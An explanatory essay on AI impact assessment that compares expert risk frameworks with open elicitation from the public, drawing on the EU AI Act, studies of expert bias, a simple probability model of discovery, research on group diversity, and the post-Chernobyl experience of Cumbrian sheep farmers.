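# Can the public see AI impacts that expert frameworks miss? Top-down and bottom-up impact assessment compared

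## What an AI impact assessment is, and who sets its questions

An AI impact assessment is an organised attempt to identify and judge the changes that an AI system brings to people, groups and society, either before or after it comes into use. The practice borrows from older assessments of effects on the environment, health, privacy and human rights, and it has no agreed form. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) describes a 2023 review that compared 38 methods for AI alone. Some concentrate on data and bias, while others prioritise consulting people or working out ethical principles.

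Assessors usually start from a list of harms that experts have drawn up. Critics object that such a list narrows what assessors look for. They propose asking people outside the field, without showing them a list, how they think AI will affect their lives and their society. Whether those people see anything the lists lack is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without first defining a few terms.

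An impact is a change, good or bad, that an AI system brings about. A harm is a bad impact that has happened. A risk is a harm that may happen, weighed by its likelihood and severity. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk by likelihood and severity (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Researchers define these terms more loosely. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) counts any possible "unfortunate occurrence" as a risk, without weighing its likelihood or severity. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) defines social impact as any effect on people and society, but concentrates on the harmful ones. The choice of word matters when researchers question the public, because a person asked to name risks has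 no reason to mention benefits.

A framework is a set of categories or questions, fixed in advance, that assessors use to decide which impacts to look for. A taxonomy is an ordered list of types of impact, which may come from experts or from sorting what other people have said. A top-down assessment starts from an expert framework, while a bottom-up assessment starts from what people say without one, and the categories come later.

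### From description to action

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual assessment as detailing a system's intended use and benefits, evaluating its risks and working out how to reduce them. In practice, this process has five steps. Suppose a company plans a lifelike video agent to hold first-round job interviews. Johnson and Heidari (2023) invented this product for a classroom study in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*.

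The assessors first describe the system's purpose, its data, and who will run it and where. Next they list the people it affects, including the candidates and the recruiters whose work it changes. Then they identify impacts. For example, the agent might score some groups of candidates lower than others, or candidates might learn to recite the keywords it rewards, as one of Johnson and Heidari's students worried. The assessors then judge how likely each impact is, how bad it would be, and for whom. Finally, they change the product, limit its use, set up a way to complain, or drop the plan.

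Assessors use expert lists mainly to identify impacts. The later steps depend on this one, because people don't weigh or prevent impacts they haven't identified. But assessors can also leave people out earlier, when they list who is affected. If that list omits the recruiters, a list of harms won't add them.

### Inside three expert frameworks

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, list 21 risks in six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. The area "Misinformation Harms", for instance, contains three risks: spreading false or misleading information, causing material harm through bad information in fields such as medicine or law, and nudging users towards unethical or illegal acts. The paper describes how the risks in each area arise. It labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated" and illustrates it with a short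 invented dialogue.

The risks on the list come from research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, from civil-society analyses and news reports, and from the authors' own experience. The news reports may have brought in some lay experience second-hand, but the authors leave deeper work with outside communities for later. The list excludes benefits, harms from training the models, risks tied to one specific application, and anything that depends on capabilities several years away.

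Solaiman and colleagues held a workshop where thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government discussed the possible impacts of systems that generate text, images, video, audio or a mixture of these. The organisers grouped the answers into broader categories, and participants at a second workshop discussed whether these could be measured. Thirty more researchers built on the result at a conference session, and a year of literature reviews followed. The framework has seven categories for a system considered apart from any use, including "disparate performance", "environmental costs" and "data and content moderation labor". Five more categories concern society, including "concentration of authority" and "labor and creativity". The framework covers only impacts that are already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods.

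The AI Risk Repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a framework built from existing ones. Slattery and colleagues searched the literature, found 17,288 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Recommendations from experts brought the total to 74 by the end of 2025. The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and sorted them by cause (human or AI, intended or not, before or after release) and by subject. The subjects are divided into seven domains and 24 subdomains, including "loss of human agency and autonomy" and "multi-agent risks". The repository does not include the likelihood or severity of the risks, and nobody has tested whether outside coders would sort them as the team did.

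To sort their material by subject, Slattery and colleagues adapted a taxonomy by Weidinger's group. The first six of their seven domains have almost the same headings as Weidinger's six areas, and the seventh, on failures and limits of AI systems, is new. Two expert lists may therefore agree because one is based on the other, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the list is complete. No framework in the collection touches on all 24 subdomains; the average is 8 and the highest is 20.

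### Three choices that the two labels hide

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" combine three separate choices: whom to ask, whether to supply categories, and who sorts and judges the answers. A study can therefore mix the two approaches. Solaiman and colleagues asked experts, which looks top-down, but gave them no list of harms, which looks bottom-up. A survey that asks the public to rate ten listed risks looks bottom-up in whom it asks and top-down in its categories.

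Other methods combine these choices differently. Bogucka and colleagues tested a one-page card of risks and benefits with 235 people, including members of the public chosen to resemble the US population. Participants read either the card or a full assessment report, then wrote an email for or against a proposed system. The lay people in the study, meaning those asked as members of society rather than for professional knowledge of AI, judged impacts that others had named. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) audit AI projects through interviews and rate the results against preset criteria, but they developed the method with non-governmental organisations and a council of several kinds of stakeholder.

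| Method | Who is asked | Categories supplied? | Who sorts and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops by Solaiman and colleagues | Experts | No harms, only five types of output | The organisers and the experts |
| Repository by Slattery and colleagues | Published expert documents | Yes, adapted from an earlier taxonomy | The research team |
| Opening free-text question by Johnson and Heidari | Students with some training in machine learning | No | The researchers |
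| Card study by Bogucka and colleagues | AI developers, compliance experts, the public | Yes, impacts already written out | The participants |
| Audit by Züger and colleagues | People interviewed about one project | Yes, criteria developed with outside groups | The auditors |

The purest bottom-up design would ask lay people, give them nothing to start from, and let them sort their own answers. The sorting is the easiest part to drop. If researchers instead code the free-text answers, sorting them into categories by hand or with a language model, expert judgement returns at the end of the process. The results then depend partly on what people wrote and partly on what the coders were prepared to recognise.

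### Four ways to miss an impact

The claim that a framework "missed" something can mean four things, and they call for different evidence.

The framework may omit the impact altogether. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately excluded training, so they leave out the working conditions of the people who label training data. An assessor who uses only their list will miss this impact. Solaiman and colleagues, however, give the same workers their own category. An impact is therefore always missed by a particular framework, and showing that experts in general overlooked it takes a much longer search.

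A framework may also name an impact too broadly. The MIT repository's subdomain for "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" covers both plagiarism in student essays and making humiliating or sexual images of a person. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, but a team could tick this one after considering only plagiarism.

A framework can also list an impact but rank it too low. Weidinger and colleagues classed overreliance on human-like chatbots as an "anticipated" risk and noted that its likelihood was not yet established. That label was fair for a list finished in summer 2021, but an assessor who dealt only with "observed" risks would have skipped this one. This kind of miss is the hardest to prove because proving it requires an agreed measure of importance, and the MIT repository, for example, does not rank its entries.

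Lastly, an impact may emerge after a list is written. The AI Act of 2024 banned a short list of practices, which did not include apps that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added them in July 2026, citing their widespread use since 2024 as a reason. At least one expert framework, by Solaiman and colleagues, had already named intimate imagery made without consent. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that their own list was likely to miss risks that become visible only with time.

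### One chatbot, two starting points

A companion chatbot is an app in which the user talks every day to an artificial character that plays a friend or partner. An assessor who starts from Weidinger and colleagues will find three relevant entries under human-computer interaction. The first is that users may treat the system as human-like and then rely on it too much or use it unsafely. Its explanation is that people respond socially to a human-like chatbot even when they know what it is, and may turn to it for psychotherapy. The second is that the system may exploit users' trust to obtain private information. The third is that its assigned gender or ethnicity may reinforce stereotypes. Other areas cover leaks of private information, bad medical advice and energy use. The MIT repository adds emotional dependence and weakened social ties.

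This is a good list of harms. It includes some that a user could hardly observe, such as a model correctly inferring a private fact that the user never stated. Weidinger and colleagues left out benefits.

Suppose someone asks three people, without giving them a list, what such an app would change for them and for those around them. The answers below are invented to show the form such material takes. A widower writes that he would sleep better with someone to say good night to. A woman writes that her husband would stop telling her about his day. A student writes that the company could change the character overnight and she would lose her friend.

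The woman's answer fits easily under weakened social ties. The student's could count as emotional dependence, but that label would miss her point that a company owns the friend. A coder might instead put it under concentration of power or create a new category. The widower's answer does not fit in any list of risks. None of the three mentioned data leaks or electricity.

Invented answers cannot show what real people would write. The closest evidence comes from Johnson and Heidari's classroom study of 38 students, all of whom had studied some machine learning. Half the teams considered the interviewing agent, and the other half considered a video agent, fairly similar to a companion, whose character each user could specify. Each student first wrote, in free text, the three issues that most needed care. Each team then completed one of three real assessment templates, from Microsoft, the Canadian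 Treasury Board or the US Chief Information Officers Council, and the students answered again.

Before using a template, students given the general-purpose agent had named deepfakes, toxic content and users' over-reliance on the agent. Afterwards, some named issues that nobody had raised before, such as job displacement and the need for audit trails. Their answers also reflected the template they had used. Five students listed stereotyping after using Microsoft's template, and no one else did. Several who had used the American template, the only one with a question about people under 18, worried about children.

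This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' case, since a framework made these students notice more, but it supports a subtler version, in which people notice what the form mentions. Every team had a template, so discussion among teammates may explain some of the general broadening of their concerns, but it is a much weaker explanation for concerns that match one template and appear nowhere else. Machine learning students are also not very representative of the public.

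### What law and standards require

Article 27 of the AI Act, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before certain high-risk systems go into use. The duty falls on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or risks in life and health insurance. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must set out six things:

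- how it will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect;
- what specific harms those groups risk;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks come true, including how people can complain.

The article does not require the deployer to ask any of those people what they expect. The Act does, however, require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers of many systems that help make decisions about people must inform the people concerned.

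The July 2026 amendment did not change the six elements. It lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the assessments they make under data protection law, and it directs the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, to provide a questionnaire template that allows this reuse. Deployers send the completed template to the supervising authority, so for these systems the AI Office will in effect write the questions. The civil-society group ECNL reports in *AI Omnibus* that the amendment moved the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to December 2027, and objects that the EU made the change without proper public consultation.

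Standards apply more widely than laws, but they are voluntary. According to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST suggests assessing good and bad impacts on individuals, groups, organisations and society. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations that adopt it to assess what their systems may do to individuals and societies, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers the impact assessment itself. Any advice these standards give on consulting affected people affects only the organisations that choose to follow it. Skoric and colleagues go further, making the engagement of affected people one of five dimensions of a meaningful assessment.

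Most people who write the templates come from inside the field. Bogucka and colleagues looked for records of who had been involved and found that Microsoft developed its template after discussions with internal collaborators. The Canadian government consulted "relevant stakeholders" but did not describe them further. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, consulted more widely for its healthcare template, interviewing potential users as well as researchers and assessment experts. Bogucka and colleagues designed their own template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts.

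## The theoretical case for asking the public, and the case against it

People who want the public to take part in impact assessment usually argue both that the public would name impacts missing from experts' lists and that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not they name anything new. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) make both arguments in *My Future with My Chatbot*. They warn that experts may fail to foresee how a technology will affect particular groups, and they argue that society should take part in decisions about high-impact AI as a matter of principle.

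Comparing lists of impacts can test only the discovery claim. Its supporters argue that experts share biases, that people know their own circumstances best, that an assessment partly creates the impacts it reports, and that varied groups search better than uniform ones. Some probability theory makes all four arguments easier to judge.

### How many people it takes to find an impact

Suppose that each person asked notices a particular impact with probability $p$, and that nobody's answer depends on anybody else's. One person overlooks the impact with probability $1-p$. Two people both overlook it with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $n$ people all overlook it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one of them names it is therefore

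$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance that one person notices | 5 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 ($p = 0.02$) | 10% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 ($p = 0.001$) | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| None ($p = 0$) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A team of five will usually miss an impact that one person in fifty would think of, while a crowd of a hundred will usually catch it. If only one person in a thousand would think of the impact, a hundred people are no more likely to catch it than the team of five was in the first case, and a 90 percent chance of catching it takes about 2,300 people. Adding people from the same pool doesn't help if nobody in it could think of the impact.

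Each extra person also adds less than the one before. With $p = 0.02$, the first person raises the chance of discovery by two percentage points and the hundredth by about a quarter of a point. Measured returns from extra raters need not follow this curve, because real people's answers are not independent. But the model still gives a reason not to treat saturation, the point at which further participants add few or no new impacts, as proof that a group has found everything. New answers also stop when nobody left in the pool could see what is missing.

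Open elicitation means asking for impacts in people's own words, without offering categories. To defend it as a way to discover impacts, its supporters must show that for some impacts $p$ is close to zero among experts and clearly higher among the public. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, hope that stories by a wide range of people will reveal "unknown unknowns". In the model, these impacts can be unknown only to the assessors, because at least one participant has to think of them.

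### Whether experts overlook the same things

The argument for asking people outside the field depends on experts sharing blind spots. If experts overlooked impacts at random, assessors could find the missing ones by asking more experts.

*Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) reviews psychological biases that might distort experts' judgments about where a technology is heading. They include anchoring (staying too close to the first figure or idea one meets), desirability bias (thinking an outcome more likely because one wants it) and the false consensus effect (assuming that others think as one does).

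The evidence from actual forecasts mostly concerns optimism. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used two Delphi studies, a German one from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. In a Delphi study, organisers question a panel of experts in several rounds and show them the panel's earlier answers between rounds. The more the panellists thought they knew about a subject, the more optimistic they were about it. They underestimated how hard it would be to make new technologies work and get people to adopt them. Top-rated experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration.

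Experts' interests affect their judgments, as does their optimism. Hussler and Rondé (2006) found in *Biais cognitifs et choix technologiques* that French experts chose research priorities that matched their own fields. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) revisited a forecasting exercise on medical devices after five years. They found both false positives and false negatives, which they attributed to the experts' motives and difficulty in thinking abstractly about what a device is for.

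So experts do err in a common direction, at least about which technologies will succeed, though whom a successful technology will hurt is a different question. The remedies in these papers also still rely on experts. Tichy recommends mixing experts with different levels of knowledge and different employers, and Apreda and colleagues propose a more systematic way of reasoning. Anchoring is not unique to experts, either. *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes* (2020) looks for such biases in scenario exercises, the method that Kieslich and colleagues want to use with the public.

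People who build a product may be more biased still. Cratsley and Fast (2023), in *"Inventor's Bias" at Work*, ran two online experiments with a total of 1,001 participants. Some participants created an AI tool for deciding on promotions and layoffs, while others judged one from the position of a chief executive, an employee or the general public. The inventors rated a poor algorithm as fairer than the others did, even after seeing figures on its poor performance, and they tended to see it as part of themselves. In the second experiment, the inventors' more favourable view also made them more eager for the organisation to keep using the tool, although it got a third of its decisions wrong.

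In their chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues cite the inventor-bias study as research on AI developers. According to USC Marshall's *Research Shows Effect of Inventor Bias on Technology, Algorithms, and AI* (2023), however, the participants only played the role of inventor. They had a stake in the product but no special knowledge of it. The result gives companies a good reason not to let designers assess their own work, but an expert from another company would solve that problem just as well as a member of the public. People who write lists of harms are also unlikely to see only a technology's benefits.

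A better reason to expect common gaps is that experts work from the same material. For example, when Slattery and colleagues reused the headings of Weidinger and colleagues, anything that fitted badly under them was again more likely to be left out. Measurement has a similar effect, according to *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021). Assessors are most likely to detect the impacts for which researchers have already built good measures. In the United States, much of the work on algorithmic fairness has measured differences between the groups that employment discrimination law protects. Harms that fall on other groups, or that have nothing to do with discrimination, are easier to overlook.

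Experts with different training might close a gap of this kind, but adding more with the same training won't. Metcalf and colleagues recommend bringing in ethnographers, behavioural scientists and design researchers, and also asking the people the system affects.

### What people know about their own lives

The case for asking those people is strongest where they experience a harm every day. Metcalf and colleagues write that they are often the foremost experts in such harms and in ways of avoiding them. With Johnson and Heidari's interviewing agent, for example, a recruiter knows which parts of her job the agent would take over and which of her informal checks it would skip. She may be almost certain to name impacts that an outside expert would almost certainly miss.

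This kind of knowledge has limits. A candidate whom the agent rejects cannot tell from one rejection that it rejects some groups more often than others. Metcalf and colleagues describe an audit of commercial facial recognition systems that found them least accurate for dark-skinned women. One woman could notice that a system had misread her face, but establishing the pattern took systematic tests. Similarly, regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that later turned out to harm children's thinking and behaviour. Metcalf and colleagues use this case to criticise the presumption that official assessments are complete, but parents could hardly have traced the damage to lead on their own.

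The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans raised a more general objection in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They agreed that scientists had often ignored people without credentials who knew something important, as in Brian Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident. But they considered such people experts through experience, and "lay expertise" a contradiction in terms. They distinguished between people who know enough to contribute to a field, people who know enough to discuss it with its practitioners, and people with no relevant knowledge. They argued that everyone has political rights in a decision about technology, but that those rights do not make someone a useful source on its technical side.

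In the discovery model, this objection applies mainly to asking people at random. Suppose that one adult in 500 works shifts set by a scheduling program, that half of those workers would name a particular impact of the program, and that nobody else would. For an adult picked at random, $p$ is then 0.001, and the chance that at least one person in a sample of a hundred adults names the impact is about 10 percent. In a sample of ten workers with such shifts, the chance is 99.9 percent. A survey that represents the whole population may therefore be a poor way to learn about an impact on a small part of it.

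Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans wrote as if everyone already agreed what a dispute was about and only needed to find the right people to settle it. He argued that in public disputes, official experts tend to define the issue before others are involved, and then treat every objection as a wrong answer to their own question. But someone who opposes a technology may accept the experts' risk estimate and still want to know what the technology is for and who will control it.

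Wynne is more convincing about the step in which assessors decide what to look for. The invented student in the companion chatbot example needed no technical experience to point out that a company could change her friend overnight. Collins and Evans are more convincing about the later steps, such as finding out how often companies make such changes and how badly users take them. Somebody who has run or studied these services is a better source on those questions than a random adult.

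### What an assessment counts as an impact

Metcalf and colleagues use the word "impact" more narrowly than most writers. They mean a stand-in for the harm people suffer, one that assessors can measure and act on. The assessors of a factory, for instance, compare the likely level of pollutants in a river with the level they would expect without the factory. People near the river may fall ill or lose their crops, but the assessors measure neither. Metcalf and colleagues argue that companies, regulators and others settle which stand-ins to use, and may settle on poor ones.

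Their starkest example is the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility's 2018 assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. The assessors worked from international lists of rights. Under the right to security, they noted that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a "key role" in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment did not mention the refugee crisis.

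The catastrophe facing the Rohingya was already well known, so no survey was needed to discover it. The failure came later, when it had to be recorded under a right, and a longer list of rights would not obviously have prevented that failure. In the discovery model, $p$ was high, but the finding was lost afterwards.

For the same reason, no one can certify a list as complete. Assessors rely on the assessment to detect harms, but their evidence that the assessment is adequate is that it detects harms. Metcalf and colleagues call this circle the "assessor's regress", after a similar one that Collins described in laboratory science, where researchers judge an instrument by whether it gives the right result but need a good instrument to know what the right result is. They argue that people who see different parts of a system can break the circle by agreeing on what an adequate assessment would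 cover, in front of a body with the power to demand changes. They name regulators, companies, affected communities and independent investigators, and argue that none of these groups sees enough alone.

That conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace expert lists with public ones, because open elicitation is also a measuring procedure. Researchers write the question and the background information, and coders later count a sentence about a widower's evenings under "loneliness". In their scenario-writing proposal, Kieslich and colleagues accept that slanted instructions will produce slanted stories, and they aim to enrich existing assessments without replacing them. They also object to the heavy use of metrics, since some impacts are much easier to measure than others. Their method can produce counts, but it presents them alongside quotations from the stories so that readers can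 check what each count represents.

The argument from measurement supports letting people describe harms in their own words before anyone supplies categories, but it doesn't establish that those people should be members of the public. They could be experts, as they were at Solaiman and colleagues' workshops. Templates steered even Johnson and Heidari's machine learning students, so specialists might benefit as much as anyone else from working without one.

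### Whether varied groups search better

Cognitive diversity means differences in what people know, notice and assume. The best-known argument for its value comes from Hong and Page (2004), who found in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team picked at random could beat a team of the best individual performers.

The team members were short search routines. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) describes the set-up and criticises it from a mathematician's point of view. Each routine searches for the highest value among 2,000 points in a ring. It uses three different step lengths between 1 and 20 in a fixed order, such as 12, 4 and 13. The routine checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It does the same with steps of 4 and 13, then repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to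 a higher value. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible routines.

Hong and Page ranked the routines by the average value they reached over all starting points, and compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Within a team, when one routine got stuck, another tried to continue from the same point, until none could improve on the result. The random team did better. Hong and Page's explanation was that the best routines resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places. When Thompson repeated the experiment, for example, three of the ten best routines used the step lengths 6, 10 and 17, in different orders.

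Hong and Page also published a theorem, which Page later said was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. Thompson showed that the theorem is false as stated, using a counterexample in which two points have the same value. Ruling out ties fixes the theorem, but she argues that the fixed version is trivial. Hong and Page assume that every routine sometimes fails when working alone, that some routine can always improve on any point except the highest, and that extra copies of a routine add nothing.

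Thompson explains the consequence with a die whose faces stand for six routines. A team chosen by fifty random throws will almost certainly include all six routines, which together always succeed. A team made up of the fifty best results from 10,000 throws will be fifty copies of the single best routine, which sometimes fails. The random team wins because it has six different routines instead of one. Real job applicants do not come in identical copies, so the theorem gives no guidance on whom to hire or whom to invite to an assessment.

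Thompson's criticism of the simulation is less decisive. Hong and Page measured the difference between two routines by comparing them position by position. In her repetition, the random team scored 131 for diversity and the best team 120. She reasoned that if diversity explained the random team's advantage, a team with the highest possible diversity score should do better still. She tried several such teams, and each did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the experiment shows the value of randomness.

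The score is crude because it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as entirely different, although both routines take the same steps. A team can therefore get the top score even if some of its members duplicate one another. Thompson's result counts against this measure of diversity and against the idea that more difference is always better, but it does not refute the explanation that the best routines get stuck in the same places.

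Later modellers have tried to identify when diversity helps. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier research in which diversity matters more than ability when a group estimates a quantity, and less when it has to solve a hard technical or mathematical problem. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes conditions under which random groups are more diverse than expert ones, including a large number of possible search methods and a problem with many solutions that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when.

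Listing impacts differs from the task in Hong and Page's model, where routines pass along a single answer and only the last version counts. People who list impacts add to a collection, so a weak contribution does not displace a good one, although somebody has to sort through the collection. The discovery model suits this task better, and its case for variety does not depend on a theorem about ability. If two people each have a 10 percent chance of noticing an impact, at least one of them will notice it 19 percent of the time. If one has a 20 percent chance and the other has none, the impact will be noticed 20 percent of the time. For a given average chance, a group whose members differ always does at least as well as one whose members are alike.

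### Shared news and separate blind spots

Variation that affects everybody at once has the opposite effect. An impact might have an even chance of getting into the news. If it does, each person names it with probability 0.04, and if it doesn't, nobody names it. The average probability is still 0.02, but the chance that at least one of a hundred people names the impact falls from 87 percent to 49 percent. Even a million people could not raise that chance above 50 percent, because they all depend on the same news coverage.

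News coverage is uneven enough to make this a concern. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, collected 91,930 English-language articles about AI published between January 2020 and June 2023. Outlets in the United States published 40 percent of them, and only 19 percent of the full set mentioned a negative impact. They did not study readers, so these figures cannot show how much people's answers come from the news. In the chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues thought that some participants who wrote about job losses were drawing on a public debate and adding their own experiences. Allaham and Diakopoulos also expect crowds to name mainly the impacts that matter in their own country and culture. Shared news and culture may therefore make the answers of a thousand Americans less independent of one another.

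Participants can also influence each other. Organisers can prevent this by collecting answers separately, but then participants can't build on one another's ideas. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) found in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* that which arrangement solves problems better depends on how skilled the people are and how complex the problem is. Gomez and Lazer (2019) ran simulations in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, and found that networks did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge were kept close together, because this preserved the differences between clusters. If the same holds for identifying AI impacts, nurses and patients, for example, should perhaps meet separately before they meet each other.

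Experts read the same papers and borrow each other's headings, so they may share blind spots. This is a reason to combine groups whose blind spots differ, not to favour the public over experts. Suppose an assessor has twenty places on a panel and there are two impacts to find. Each expert has a 10 percent chance of noticing the first and no chance of noticing the second, while the reverse is true of each lay participant. Twenty experts find the first impact 88 percent of the time and never find the second. Ten experts and ten lay participants find each impact 65 percent of the time, and both 42 percent of the time. Replacing ten of the experts with lay participants therefore lowers the chance of finding the first impact by 23 points but raises the chance of finding the second by 65.

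The numbers are made up, and different ones could reverse the advice. If lay participants notice neither impact, mixing the panel only lowers the chance of finding the first. Both groups could also be experts. In 2010, the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* warned forecasters about relying mainly on Western experts and sources. An expert from another continent may notice an impact that the first expert and a neighbour would both miss. Only comparing lay people's answers with the experts' can show whether lay people see what the experts in a given assessment miss.

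### The right to be heard

The legitimacy claim does not depend on that comparison. If a city plans to use an algorithm to decide who gets housing, the applicants have a claim to be heard even if the city's consultants have already thought of everything the applicants will say. And finding ten impacts that the consultants overlooked would not by itself entitle a crowd to decide whether the city may use the algorithm.

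The two claims also call for different samples. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* distinguishes several meanings of "diversity" and warns that confusing them leads to unjustified conclusions. A group can be diverse because it contains many types of member or because it mirrors a population. The first kind is more useful for discovery. An organiser can recruit far more night-shift nurses than their share of the population would justify, and can stop when they have nothing new to add. For legitimacy, the hundredth person who worries about losing a job matters as much as the first, so she should be included even if "job displacement" is already on the list.

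Asking people to name impacts also doesn't give them much say. A participant can write a thoughtful answer, and a researcher can code it correctly, without either of them influencing the company that runs the system. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) would go further and give the public standing in court, access to a company's documentation, and the chance to contest both that documentation and the overseer's judgment. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* counts public consultation and means of redress as separate components of an assessment, and a survey might contribute to consultation but provides no redress.

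The claims overlap when assessors rank impacts, because the right rank for an impact depends partly on how much it matters, and to whom. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues say that deciding what counts as an impact is an ethical choice, because it puts some people's concerns ahead of others'. If the public ranks loneliness above data leaks and experts do the reverse, the difference alone does not show that either group has overlooked anything.

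## Case reports: what lay knowledge added to earlier technologies and to AI assessments

The Cumbrian sheep farmers Wynne argued about with Collins and Evans are the best-known example of people outside a science knowing something that its practitioners did not. They were right about some things and half right about another, but they did not spot the scientific mistake that caused most of the damage.

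### The sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto upland Britain. Government scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, expecting the ban to last three weeks. In July it extended the ban indefinitely. Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026) reports that the initial restrictions across the country covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, a fifth of the national flock.

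The three-week forecast wrongly assumed that the lambs would take in no more caesium. Given that assumption, it was reasonable. A lamb excretes caesium fast enough to halve the level in its body every 12 days. Officials had measured 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000, so a lamb at that level would have fallen below the limit in about a week. The scientists expected caesium to bind to the soil and stay out of the new grass, as it does in alkaline clay. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so plant roots took it up and the lambs ate it again.

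Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which draws on long interviews with the farmers, explains how the specialists made this mistake. Researchers had studied how peaty soils erode and how deep substances sink into them, but not how caesium behaves in them chemically. Nothing in his account suggests that the farmers knew any better. Everyone learned of the error over the next two years, as the sheep stayed contaminated. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known about the problem and warned the government at the time, but that a physicist's way of thinking dominated the official advisory bodies. If they remembered correctly, scientists in another discipline had the missing knowledge, and a wider choice of experts would have supplied it.

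The farmers knew how a hill farm works. The clearest example is a trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different concentrations on plots of fell and fenced sheep in on each plot to compare them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers objected that their sheep were used to roaming open hillsides and would lose condition inside a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway but later quietly dropped the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

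Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on valley pasture, where the grass was cleaner. But a hill farm has very little valley grass. If a farmer sells twenty fat lambs, the next twenty fatten faster on what is left. If he keeps them all, they strip the pasture within days, which also harms the next year's breeding. Some farmers who followed the advice lost compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

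Both warnings concerned the official response to the fallout, so even a very thorough list of the effects of radioactive caesium could have missed them. In the terms used for frameworks, this is a miss by omission. The people best placed to fill the gap were those whose daily work the remedy depended on, though an agricultural adviser with years on hill farms might have filled it as well. The scientists needed someone who knew about valley grass, whatever that person's credentials.

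The farmers' suspicions about Sellafield are harder to judge. The area that stayed under restrictions formed a crescent close to this nuclear site, formerly called Windscale, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills. Many farmers thought the contamination came from there. The scientists replied that they could tell the two sources apart, because the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about 2 to 1 in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about 10 to 1 in older material from Sellafield. They told public meetings that the samples clearly matched Chernobyl fallout. Later they conceded that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

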